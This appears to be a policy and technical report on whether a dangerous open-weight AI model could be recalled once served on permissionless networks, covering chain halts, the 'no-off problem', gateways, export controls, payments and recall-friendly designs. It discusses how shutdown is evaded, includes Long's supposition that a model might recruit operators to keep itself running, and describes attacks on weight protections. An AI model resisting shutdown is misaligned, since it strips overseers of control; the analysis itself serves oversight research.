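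Gonka's experience suggests that hosts respond to such differences. Gonka multiplies the computing power that each host proves by a number specific to the model. When these numbers were fixed, Gonka found that all the hosts with one type of hardware tended to switch to the same model. Since October it has been able to adjust the numbers automatically, usually by 0.5–5% about once a day, to spread hosts evenly across its three models.

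Supporters of a recalled model could try to put its funding beyond anyone's control by locking money in a blockchain program that nobody can change and that pays any node for serving the model. The program would need a way to verify that a node had run the model. Delphi Digital reports that a full mathematical proof multiplies the computing work by roughly 10,000 and takes about 150 seconds per token for a Llama 3 model. Methods that need less computing rely on people to check the work or challenge false claims, and those people could refuse. Even so, supporters who accepted some cheating by nodes could probably keep a small service running.

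A dispute on Bittensor suggests that control over rewards may be concentrated. On 9 April 2026 Covenant AI, which had trained a 72-billion-weight model on the network, announced that it was leaving. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, explained the decision by accusing Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant's subnets, shutting down their infrastructure on his own authority, and selling tokens to put pressure on the company. Three people share the key that approves changes to the network, and Dare claimed that Steeves effectively controls all three.

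Central control was therefore the main complaint. Steeves responded on social media without addressing the accusations, and some users thought Covenant had treated its community badly by leaving without warning. If Dare is right, one person could cut off a whole subnet's income, which would be very useful to a government seeking a recall. But after the payments stopped, Covenant took its work elsewhere, and the operators of a recalled model could do the same. Steeves also predicted that the departure would produce the first Bittensor subnets to run "headless", meaning without a controlling team. An authority would have one fewer party to approach on such a subnet.

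### Halting or reversing the chain

The Opentensor Foundation, which runs Bittensor, stopped the project's whole blockchain in July 2024 after attackers uploaded a malicious copy of its software to a public package library. The copy stole the private keys of people who used it for certain transactions. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) reports that the theft began at 19:06 UTC on 2 July, that the foundation noticed unusual transfers at 19:26, and that by 19:41 it had put the validators behind a firewall and halted all transactions. The foundation could act within 15 minutes because it controlled these validators, which add blocks to the chain and are separate from the validators that score miners.

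The attacker had already taken about 32,000 tokens, worth $8 million, and transactions were still suspended a day and a half later. Protos' *‘Decentralized’ AI network Bittensor halted in response to $8M hack* notes that many people think such powers contradict a network's claim to be decentralised. It compares the halt with one at BNB Chain in October 2022, when validators paused the network after a theft of about $600 million and kept $430 million of it from leaving.

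Ethereum went further in 2016 and reversed a theft. That June, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the blockchain, and took 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. The fund's rules delayed any withdrawal for several weeks, which gave people time to debate a response. On 20 July, most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to a program from which investors could reclaim it, without changing other users' transactions. A minority rejected the change on principle and continued the original chain, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was not reversed.

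Berachain was one of two smaller networks that stopped in late 2025. In November, attackers drained more than $100 million from the exchange Balancer across several blockchains. Berachain's own exchange used Balancer's code, so Berachain's validators halted the whole chain and restarted it with modified software. A trading-bot operator who had ended up with about $12.8 million of users' money returned it.

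Flow's validators halted their network on 27 December, after an attacker had created counterfeit tokens and moved about $3.9 million out. The Flow Foundation proposed to restore the ledger to its state before the attack, which would have erased several hours of transactions. Alex Smirnov, co-founder of deBridge, a company that moves assets between blockchains, objected that nobody had consulted his company and that a rollback could do more damage than the theft. It would have duplicated any tokens that users had moved off Flow during those hours, and users who had moved tokens in might have lost them. He urged validators not to cooperate. The foundation dropped the rollback, kept the legitimate transactions and had the counterfeit tokens destroyed.

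Cardano's operators repaired their network without stopping it. On 21 November 2025 a malformed transaction split the chain in two, and both branches kept growing while operators installed a fix. The Cardano Foundation's *November 2025 Incident* reports that the network was back on a single chain within about 14 hours. According to Intersect's *Cardano mainnet incident*, nobody used a central kill switch or rolled back the chain. Gonka also needed its hosts' cooperation in February 2026. Its *Announcements* (2026) asked them to install a patch so that the network could safely resume producing blocks, and warned that nodes running the old software might halt.

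These cases show that operators can act together quickly, even on a network with no one in charge. But in nearly all of them the operators were protecting their own money, since a theft or a broken chain lowers the value of the tokens they hold. In a recall, they would give up income to protect strangers. A government could change that incentive with fines, but only for operators it could identify.

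Halting the chain might not interrupt service of the model. On a network like Chutes, requests travel over the ordinary internet from the company's interface to the miners, and the chain mainly handles registration, scores and rewards. During a halt, miners could keep answering requests as long as they expected payment later. The Bittensor halt is not evidence either way, because it happened before Chutes launched.

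Reversing the ledger would not delete the weights either. It worked for the stolen ether because a token balance exists only as a ledger entry, so the money moves when the network's computers agree on a different entry. A model's weights are a file on somebody's disk. Restoring last week's ledger could erase an operator's registration and earnings since then, but the file would remain and the operator could register again.

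Operators who rejected a recall could also start their own network with the model still listed, much as a minority kept Ethereum Classic alive. Much of the software behind these networks is open source, including most of Chutes' validator and mining tools, so they could copy it. They would still have to attract customers and persuade people that their new token was worth something, though a popular model might make both easier.

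### The no-off problem

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes how hard it is to stop a model when no one can force its operators to quit. Alexander Long works at Pluralis Research, a company that wants large groups of strangers to train and run models together in return for part-ownership. A few people can shut down a model in a data centre by cutting the power, but a model on a network runs for as long as enough nodes stay online to hold it. Stopping it requires nearly all the operators to leave at about the same time, and the more valuable the model is, the more each of them loses by leaving. Potential new operators also have to turn down the income that the others gave up. Long adds that a model able to influence people might recruit more operators. He considers the difficulty of stopping a model the most serious long-term risk of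 his own proposal.

How many nodes are "enough" depends on the design. Suppose that 220 nodes run a model and each independently has a 90% chance of leaving after a recall notice. If every node holds the whole model, as nodes normally do on Chutes, the service ends only if all of them leave:

0.9^220 ≈ 1 in 12 billion

On average 22 nodes remain, each able to answer requests, though the network has lost nine-tenths of its capacity. Now suppose that the model is split into 22 parts with ten nodes on each, and that nodes can't switch parts. The service then needs at least one survivor for every part:

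(1 − 0.9^10)^22 ≈ 0.008%

A split model is thus much easier to stop, but Petals removes most of that advantage by letting nodes switch which part of the model they serve. Any 22 remaining nodes could then serve the whole model if they could still obtain the missing weights, and the chance that at least 22 remain is slightly above 50%. Assuming that nodes decide independently overstates the model's chance of staying available on a network like Chutes, where one company can withdraw the model from every node at once.

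Long uses Bitcoin mining to show how much hardware people will run for payment. According to Long, mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times the power that the 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use. The comparison overstates the danger for AI, because Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that can't run language models. But Bitcoin mining does show that people will keep machines running for years for a reward that no company guarantees.

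Long suggests that if a dangerous model is still in training, outsiders could join the network as an emergency measure and deliberately contribute bad calculations, accepting that they would lose their deposits. This works only if the network checks a sample of the work, and it fails once checking takes little compute and catches nearly all bad work. In inference networks, strict checks like those at Chutes help a recall if the company running them cooperates, but they also make it harder for an outside authority to disrupt the service by joining it.

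An authority could instead rent hardware, join Gonka as a host and vote to remove the model. Since October, new hosts have had no voting power until they have proved their computing capacity for one full period of about a day. This protects the network against sudden takeovers, and would also delay this kind of recall.

Long argues that shared ownership reduces the overall risk from advanced AI despite the no-off problem. A few companies and governments would no longer control the most capable models or race one another to build them. Everyone could see a model's training data and how it was trained. Nobody could remove the safeguards alone, because any change would need the agreement of many participants.

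The last of these benefits requires that no participant can ever extract the full weights, so the open-weight models on today's networks cannot provide it. Openness about training could help people find a defect sooner, and spreading control limits what any one company can do with a model. But Long's argument also relies on the participants to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous. On a network that ties both votes and rewards to computing power, the participants with the most votes would often be those who earn the most from keeping the model running.

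## Cutting off gateways, computing power and payments

The strongest case that a recall can work in practice is that operators who ignore it still depend on other companies for customers, machines and money. Copies of the weights will survive, but few people can run a large model well without services that a government or developer can pressure. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Kryś and colleagues see the specialised hardware needed to serve a model at scale as the obvious chokepoint, and they expect controls on it to stay relevant for the foreseeable future.

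### How much hardware a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the model's weights in fast memory. Their size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. At 4 bits each, a common level of compression, 27 billion weights take up 13.5 GB and a trillion take up 500 GB. The software needs additional memory for each conversation in progress.

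At 4 bits per weight, a 27-billion-weight model fits on a good gaming graphics card. A trillion-weight model needs a data-centre server, such as one with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which together hold 1,128 GB. The largest open-weight models don't fit even on that server. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. They take up 1,400 GB.

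Someone who only wants a private copy needs less hardware. According to the security company Dragos, the cheapest complete machine for running models at home or in an office is Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that costs $6,950. It has 128 GB of memory, and several can run one model together. The table shows how many each model would need, allowing 20% more memory than its weights take up. One of the models is Beam, an open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) gives Beam's size as 501 billion weights.

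| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Desktop machines | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights | 13.5 GB | 1, or a gaming computer | $6,950 or less |
| Beam, 501 billion | 251 GB | 3 | $20,850 |
| 1 trillion weights | 500 GB | 5 | $34,750 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 14 | $97,300 |

Such a setup would be slow but usable. For each token, the machines must read every weight it requires from memory. Beam uses only 23 billion of its weights at a time, or 11.5 GB. A DGX Spark reads about 273 GB a second, so the upper limit is 273 / 11.5, or about 24 tokens a second. Adding machines doesn't raise this limit, because each token passes through them in turn. A criminal group could run a very capable model for the price of a car, and no gateway operator, cloud company or payment firm would need to know.

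Serving the public takes far more computing power. A data-centre chip reads memory more than 15 times as fast as the desktop machine, and each time a server reads the weights, it can produce tokens for many users at once. This is the main reason commercial services are so cheap.

Pooling small machines over the internet has not closed the gap. Petals eventually reached up to 6 tokens a second on the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, and c0mpute's seven graphics cards reached about 30 in 2026 on a model ten times larger. At that speed, seven cards produce about 2.6 million tokens a day. Matching the 6.8 billion a day that Chutes was handling for OpenRouter would take about 2,600 such groups, or 18,000 cards. That estimate is too high, because a group could serve several people at once, and most of the tokens OpenRouter counts come from users, which a model processes much faster than it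 writes its own. But even a tenth as many cards would be hard to assemble for a model that most hosts had dropped.

Volunteers have assembled more than that for a popular cause. Kryś and colleagues point to Folding@Home, which simulates proteins on people's home computers and had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak. If each card had 8 GB of memory, together they could have held 1,600 copies of Kimi K3. They warn that AI is a different kind of work, so the number of cards is a poor guide to how fast a model would run on them.

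The hardware argument also weakens as small models improve. Ansari notes that developers can now fit abilities that once required cloud computing into models that run on consumer hardware. If a recalled model has 27 billion weights, or if somebody distils its dangerous ability into a model of that size, pressure on data centres will achieve little.

### Gateways

In November 2026 OpenRouter showed how quickly a gateway can take away a provider's customers. Rašić's *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (2026) reports that OpenRouter offers more than 600 models from over 80 providers. Over several months, researchers at Dragos had sent about two million prompts to popular AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login keys, so if anyone tried to use them, the researchers could tell which prompt had leaked. At least three providers showed signs of leaking customers'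 data, according to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

On 22 November OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers. It had also withdrawn its "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's version of one model. The label is a promise that a provider doesn't keep users' prompts.

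OpenRouter did not name the three providers. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala had been getting most of its traffic from OpenRouter, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and after 11 November it got none. That was six to eleven times what Chutes was handling for OpenRouter at the latest count. A gateway could presumably also cut off traffic to a permissionless network that relied on it.

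OpenRouter probably lost little business when it lost Phala. Miller puts OpenRouter's total at roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, so Phala's busiest days came to only about 0.3% of it, and customers could presumably get most of the same models from other providers on the site. OpenRouter would lose much more by delisting a popular model from every provider. It also kept selling WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it, so a developer's withdrawal of a model may not be enough to make a gateway delist it. If OpenRouter did delist a model, that could also affect Hugging Face, where it began powering inference in November.

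Resellers offer a way around a gateway's decision to delist a model. anoni.net's Chinese-language edition, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), reports that requests often pass through more than one intermediary before they reach the machine that runs the model. Dragos found markets in which the lowest bidder takes each request, and the sellers it traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. A gateway that delists a recalled model could keep sending requests to one of these sellers, who might be running the same model under another name. OpenRouter is now checking where its providers forward requests. Customers who want a particular model can also bypass the gateway and go straight to the provider.

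### Cloud hosts

Many node operators rent their machines from companies that can disconnect them. Ansari reviews proposals to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, keep records and enforce rules on a regulator's behalf. He points out that identity checks suit training better than inference, because training involves a few large customers with long jobs, while inference involves huge numbers of small, automated requests. But a recall doesn't require identifying the users, and someone who rents an eight-chip server for months to run a node looks much like a training customer.

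Another advantage of a host's cut-off is that it stops a server from serving altered copies of a model as well as the original. Retraining can remove the safeguards inside a model, but Ansari finds that controls in the platform around it can survive.

Hosts would first have to know which servers to disconnect. A cloud company doesn't normally look at the files on a rented machine, and the customer may have encrypted them. Some hosts now sell machines that prevent the host's own staff from seeing what is being processed, and Phala's machines are meant to do the same. A host acting on a recall would mostly depend on tips, public listings and its customers' honesty.

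Operators who are cut off can also move to another host. In November 2022 the German company Hetzner, whose terms forbid cryptocurrency nodes, cut off more than 1,000 machines on the Solana blockchain network. Those machines accounted for about a fifth of the tokens that secured the network. Solana kept running, and the operators found other hosts. Moving would be harder for the operators of a large AI model while suitable chips are scarce, and harder still if the big cloud providers acted together.

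### Chips and remote computing

The US government has more influence over chips than over weights, because American technology goes into nearly all of the best chips. Since 19 November 2026, a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Exporters also need a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States.

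The rule closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent the best American chips abroad even though they could not buy them. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Harvard Law Review notes that the government had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule avoids that difficulty by applying to the chips that go into a data centre. A bill that has passed the House would extend the controls to remote access itself.

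The rule affects a recall only indirectly. It is meant to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models, and it doesn't cover which models a data centre may run. An operator in Ohio or Berlin who already owns the chips can load any model. But fewer new chips may reach countries where permissionless networks hope to grow, including Singapore, where Chutes has proposed placing one of its providers. Data centres must also investigate who owns their customers, which would create records that investigators could use in a recall. An operator with a single server would probably be too small to count as significant.

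Kryś and colleagues suggest extending export controls to the speed of a chip's memory and to the equipment that links chips within a server. Their proposal is aimed at training, but the same parts also limit how many users a server can handle. Any such control would take years to affect a recall because it would apply only to new hardware.

### What Washington has considered for Chinese models

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the US government has considered several ways to discourage American companies from using them. These proposals are based on a model's origin, not a defect in a particular model, but they would work through the same hosts and gateways as a recall.

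According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials considered four such measures in 2025, but colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked them all. Kimi K3's release in July 2026 revived interest in them. The table gives the latest known status of each measure.

| Measure | What it would do | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Require a licence for exports to the listed developers | An interagency panel approved more than 100 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, by June; no listing of open-weight developers by mid-October |
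| Executive order on hosting | Let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches | Dropped in 2025; under discussion again by September |
| Security advisory | Warn US companies against using Chinese models | Dropped in 2025; still an option in August |
| Supply-chain rules | Restrict Chinese models under the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers | Drafted and dropped in 2025; still an option in August |
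| Treasury sanctions | Forbid Americans to deal with a developer | "On the table" in September, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | Bill, introduced 1 October |
| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Bar the Defense Department from using models by named Chinese developers, and models derived from them | Bill, not yet law in October |

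*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held back the Entity List additions to avoid friction with Beijing. Axios writes that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Formally, though, the list restricts what companies may send to the listed firm. An American host that already has the weights sends the developer nothing by running them, so a listing would work mainly by deterring cautious companies. Treasury sanctions could reach further, but the law behind them exempts "informational materials", and hosts could argue that published weights qualify.

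Holding hosts liable would come closest to enforcing a recall. A large host would probably drop a model as soon as its lawyers thought a claim was likely, and Chutes, a Delaware company, would face the same risk. Liability would deter volunteers less because they have little money to lose, and an American order would not bind a host in another country.

As Zhou explains, the Senate's defence bill would also cover altered copies, including any model substantially derived from a restricted one by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. To enforce this, officials would need a reliable way to tell which models are derived.

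Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a warning to the government against broad restrictions on open models, Lawfare reports. Anthropic and Amazon did not sign, according to ComplexDiscovery. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed-model companies of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that excellent open-source models "should be used". Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when more companies host their own.

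Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reports that downloadable weights could make a ban on Chinese models nearly impossible to enforce. This is a good objection to banning possession but a weaker one to banning public hosting, because public hosts have to advertise. *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting any model onto the market if it passes safety tests before release and repeatedly afterwards. A failed test would at least give hosts a clear reason to drop a model.

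In August the White House chose not to restrict published models through its new testing framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Tech Policy Press thinks the industry campaign overshot because it targeted export controls on Chinese models but also helped keep open models out of the government's risk review. One source told Axios that the real pressure on Chinese models was "slower and more durable" than a ban and came from procurement rules, threats of listing and public campaigns against companies that use the models.

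A model could be hard to withdraw once it is widely used. In a report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The report's foreword compares them with Huawei network equipment, which small carriers kept buying after a House committee warned against it in 2012, and which then took years and billions of dollars to remove. Replacing a model should be much cheaper than replacing a radio mast, but a company has to know which of its products contain the model.

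China could also restrict the supply of new models. Uren reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export limits on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Such limits would leave permissionless networks with fewer new models to serve, though they could keep the ones they already had.

### Exchanges and payment firms

Operators paid in tokens have to convert at least some of them into ordinary money, because electricity companies and landlords rarely accept tokens. Most do this through an exchange. An exchange can refuse to trade a network's token, and a card company can refuse to process payments from the network's customers. Governments can order either to refuse, and both tend to be cautious because they need licences and bank accounts.

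Delisting a network's token affects every operator, including those that don't serve the recalled model. Suppose an operator earns $1 an hour in fees and $2 in tokens whichever model it serves. If exchanges delist the token and its price halves, the operator earns $2 an hour instead of $3, but it has no more reason than before to drop the recalled model. Delisting works only if the network's participants decide to remove that model to get the token relisted.

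The effect may not last either. In February 2024 Binance, the largest exchange, announced that it would drop Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom. Its price fell by about a third, but by May 2025 it was more than double its level before the announcement. People can still trade such tokens directly with each other or on exchanges that run as programs on a blockchain.

Pressure from payment companies was a main reason the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people in 2025. But Civitai's card processor withdrew anyway, and the site stayed online with other payment methods. Petals involves no payments, so card companies would have no leverage over it.

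### The test of Tornado Cash

The US government has already tried to stop Tornado Cash, a program with no operator, by putting pressure on the people and services around it. Tornado Cash started on Ethereum in 2019. It lets people pay a fixed sum into a shared pool and later withdraw the same sum to a new address. A cryptographic proof shows that the person withdrawing made one of the deposits, but not which one. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change its main smart contracts, the programs that run it, so nobody could alter or remove them.

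On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury accused the service of laundering more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Within days, GitHub took down the code, the website went offline, two firms that connect most users' wallets to Ethereum blocked requests to Tornado Cash, and Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze the coins it could reach. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, measured a 68% fall in deposits over the next 30 days.

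Ethereum's own operators also began to refuse. On some days that November, about three-quarters of new blocks came through intermediaries that left out transactions under sanctions. But a transaction needs only one willing block producer, and a new block appears every 12 seconds. If a share c of producers refuse, the average wait is:

12 / (1 − c) seconds

If 50% of block producers refuse a transaction, the wait is 24 seconds. At 75% it is 48 seconds, and at 99% it is still only 20 minutes. Researchers found that the actual delay rose from about 16 seconds in August to about 29 in November. A request to a model likewise needs only one willing node. But the comparison makes the networks look harder to block than they are, because a block producer can include a transaction at almost no cost, while a node has to own hardware that can run the model.

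Use of Tornado Cash later recovered. It took in about $1.9 billion in the first half of 2024, more than in all of 2023. In March 2024 Elliptic, another tracing company, reported that Lazarus was using it again, after police had seized the rival service the hackers had moved to. The sanctions deterred many ordinary users for longer than they deterred the thieves who prompted them. If the users of a dangerous model behaved the same way, pressure on gateways and payments would mostly deter the people least likely to cause harm.

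Six users then sued over the sanctions, with funding from the exchange Coinbase. On 26 November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law let the Treasury block the property of foreign persons. The judges held that contracts nobody can change are not property, because nobody can own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

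That ruling would give an inference network little protection, because every server that runs a model has an owner who can switch it off. A program that only pays nodes might be protected if its creators had given up all control over it, but the machines it paid for would not be.

Prosecutors had more success against the people who built Tornado Cash. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. The contracts kept running throughout. The prospect of prison might persuade the developers of an inference network to add a mechanism for dropping models, but Storm's conviction depended on a licensing requirement for financial businesses.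 American law requires no comparable licence to serve an AI model, so prosecutors would have to find another offence.

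## Making a model recallable before it is released

The measures discussed so far begin after outsiders have obtained weights they can run. A developer could instead release a model in a form that outsiders can use but not copy, or that works only with a permission someone can withdraw. This could help with future models, but not with the open-weight models that permissionless networks serve today, because ordinary copies of those already exist.

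### Models that no participant can copy

Long's plan for jointly owned models, which gave rise to the no-off problem, works only if nobody can extract the full weights. Splitting a model across nodes doesn't guarantee this, because someone can leave and rejoin under new names until they have held every part. Suppose a model has 20 parts, each held by three nodes, and an attacker who controls 1% of the nodes gets new random positions every 30 seconds. After two hours, the attacker has about a 99% chance of having collected the whole model.

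Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose a way to make parts collected at different times useless together. A layer of a model multiplies its input by a matrix, a grid of weights. If one node holds the matrix W1 and the next holds W2, together they compute W2·W1. The first node now picks a random matrix T that has an inverse, T⁻¹, which undoes its effect. It replaces W1 with T·W1, and the second node replaces W2 with W2·T⁻¹. The two changes cancel out:

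(W2·T⁻¹)(T·W1) = W2·W1

The numbers on both nodes have now changed, but the model gives the same answers. The nodes delete T and later repeat the process with a new T. Real models perform other operations between these multiplications, and most of the paper's algebra deals with fitting the transforms around those operations.

The table shows an example with 2×2 matrices, with a semicolon separating the rows. At the earlier time, T is [0 −1; 1 0]. By the later time, further transforms have changed the combined effect to [1 0; 0 −1].

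| Parts used | First node | Second node | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | [1 2; 0 1] | [1 0; 1 1] | [1 2; 1 3] |
| Both from the earlier time | [0 −1; 1 2] | [0 1; −1 1] | [1 2; 1 3] |
| Both from the later time | [1 2; 0 −1] | [1 0; 1 −1] | [1 2; 1 3] |
| First earlier, second later | [0 −1; 1 2] | [1 0; 1 −1] | [0 −1; −1 −3] |

Given the input (1, 1), the real model returns (3, 4) and the mixed one returns (−1, −4).

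To repair the mixture, an attacker needs the combined effect of every transform between the two times. A node knows the transforms it took part in, so it could repair a mixture of parts that are one step apart. The protocol therefore makes newcomers wait two steps before they join. In a standard language model, the attacker then has to hold every part within three consecutive steps. By the paper's formula, the attacker with 1% of the nodes has roughly a one in a quadrillion chance of doing this within a year.

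The protection weakens quickly as an attacker's share of the nodes grows. On the same assumptions, an attacker with 10% of the nodes would succeed in about a week. Long and colleagues suggest extra defences, such as keeping each node on the same part, but they still assume that most participants are honest and that no attacker controls more than a small fraction of the network.

The researchers tested the method on two small models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. After 10,000 transforms the models' predictions had barely changed, although nodes that run at low precision need to keep a more precise copy of their part on disk. Applying a transform every 30 seconds slowed the model by about 3% and used 10% more graphics memory. When the researchers combined Llama parts from different times, the result was no better than an untrained model, and repairing it took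 at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model from scratch.

These were simulations on a single machine. Long and colleagues describe an attack that needs less computation, in which someone gets the same text through the model at both times and solves for the missing transform. They consider it impractical and easy to prevent. The design doesn't stop distillation either. A developer who trains the model elsewhere and then splits it up still has the original file.

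A recall of such a model would not have to deal with copies on hubs or private disks. It would also be more final. When nodes leave Petals, others can download the missing layers again, but here no spare copy exists. If every node holding one part disappears before passing it on, the network has to retrain that part or lose the model. Take 22 parts with ten nodes on each. If an authority switched off half the nodes at random, the chance of wiping out at least one part would be:

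1 − (1 − 0.5^10)^22 ≈ 2%

If an authority switched off 90% of the nodes, the model would almost certainly be lost. An authority that knew which ten nodes held the same part could achieve this by switching off only those ten, but the protocol is designed to hide which nodes hold the same part.

### Files that need permission to run

Another proposal lets users keep the whole model on their own machines. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) describe a format meant to be open-access, monetizable and loyal. Several of them work for the Sentient Foundation, which is building a platform for community-owned AI. For each request, the user sends the owner a short code computed from the text, such as a hash, and the owner returns a permission valid only for that request. The model needs this permission to answer normally and gives poor answers without it.

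This would be close to ideal for a recall. The owner would stop issuing permissions, and every copy would become useless, including copies the owner didn't know about. But the user has the file and can edit it. If the software only checks for a valid permission before running the model, the user can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to build the check into the model's calculations so that removing it ruins the model.

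They prove that no such scheme can be perfect, because an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permissions could reconstruct the model from its answers. The owner therefore has to limit how many answers each user gets. They also prove that the format is possible in principle with indistinguishability obfuscation, a mathematical way of hiding how a program works, but nobody can yet use it on anything as large as a language model.

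A more developed option is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Users would run an encrypted model and get an encrypted answer that only the owner could decrypt. Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times. A model that normally writes 30 tokens a second would take between 33 seconds and almost an hour per token. The owner could also read every answer. Disguising the check with ordinary software tricks barely slows the model, but offers no guarantee against a skilled attacker.

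The system the group has built, OML 1.0, detects unauthorized use afterward instead of blocking it in advance. The owner trains the model to give particular responses to a set of secret questions, called fingerprints. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) describes the procedure. A company that wants to serve the model signs an agreement, receives its own fingerprinted version and must get permission from Sentient's platform for each request. Checkers pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the company returns the secret response with no permission on record for that request, it has broken the agreement and can lose its deposit. A company that hides 5% of its traffic has about a 5% chance of escaping detection in 60 independent checks (0.95^60).

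The fingerprints are fairly durable. Cheng and colleagues put about 1,000 into a model with 7 billion weights, and the model lost almost no accuracy. When it held up to 2,000, about half or more survived fine-tuning. Cheng's slides on *OML* report 24,576 fingerprints in a version of Llama 3.1.

OML 1.0 can only penalize a host that ignores a recall. The penalty could deter a host whose deposit is worth more than the income from continuing to run the model, but it wouldn't stop the model from running. Cheng acknowledges in the slides that a host's access can't be reversed once granted and that the checks miss private use. OML 1.0 also falls short of the standard he sets for high-risk uses, where he argues that control has to come before the model answers because no payment can make up for the harm.

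Some researchers have built models that need a secret key to work properly. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) presents one whose accuracy drops to near-random guessing without the key. A model file stolen without its key is therefore useless to the thief. The key helps less in a recall, because the people already running the model have it and can keep it.

### Keys for approved machines only

Of the methods available now, running a model on protected hardware comes closest to making it recallable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the general approach, confidential computing, in which a machine keeps its memory encrypted, restricts what can enter and leave, and proves which software it is running.

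*Amulet* (2025) explains how a model can be delivered to such a machine. The user downloads an encrypted file that is useless without a key. The protected part of the processor then sends a signed report on its software to a server. If the server approves the report, the processor obtains the key and decrypts the model inside the protected area, where the machine's owner can't see it. In Amulet's own design, the processor then scrambles the weights so that an ordinary graphics card can do most of the computation without exposing the original weights.

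To recall a model, whoever runs the key server would set it to stop issuing keys for the model's encrypted file. A node already running the model could continue until it restarted, because the decrypted weights would still be in its memory. After that, it would have only the encrypted file. The same mechanism could replace the model if the server issued a key for a corrected version instead. Chutes already withholds keys in a similar way, but this protects the network and not the weights, which are mostly available elsewhere.

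Several companies now use protected graphics chips, which Cheng and colleagues had described as not yet on the market, and Miller reports that OpenAI was testing them in November 2026. The protection causes a modest slowdown. In 2024, researchers at Phala, which sells this kind of service, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most language-model requests on Nvidia's H100 chips.

Everyone has to trust the chip maker, the approved software and the key server. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes a file format for encrypted weights, assumes that the key server is secure. The harder problem on a permissionless network is that the machine's owner may be an attacker. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with physical access can read unencrypted weights from a graphics chip's memory, even on hardware built for confidential computing. Researchers have broken earlier generations of protected processors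 many times, and manufacturers have had to repair or replace them.

An attacker needs to extract the weights only once, since they can then publish the decrypted file. If 1,000 operators each have a 0.1% chance of extracting the weights, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Protected hardware would therefore be safer in a few guarded data centres than in a network that anyone can join. A network could accept only machines in trusted data centres, but this would make it less open.

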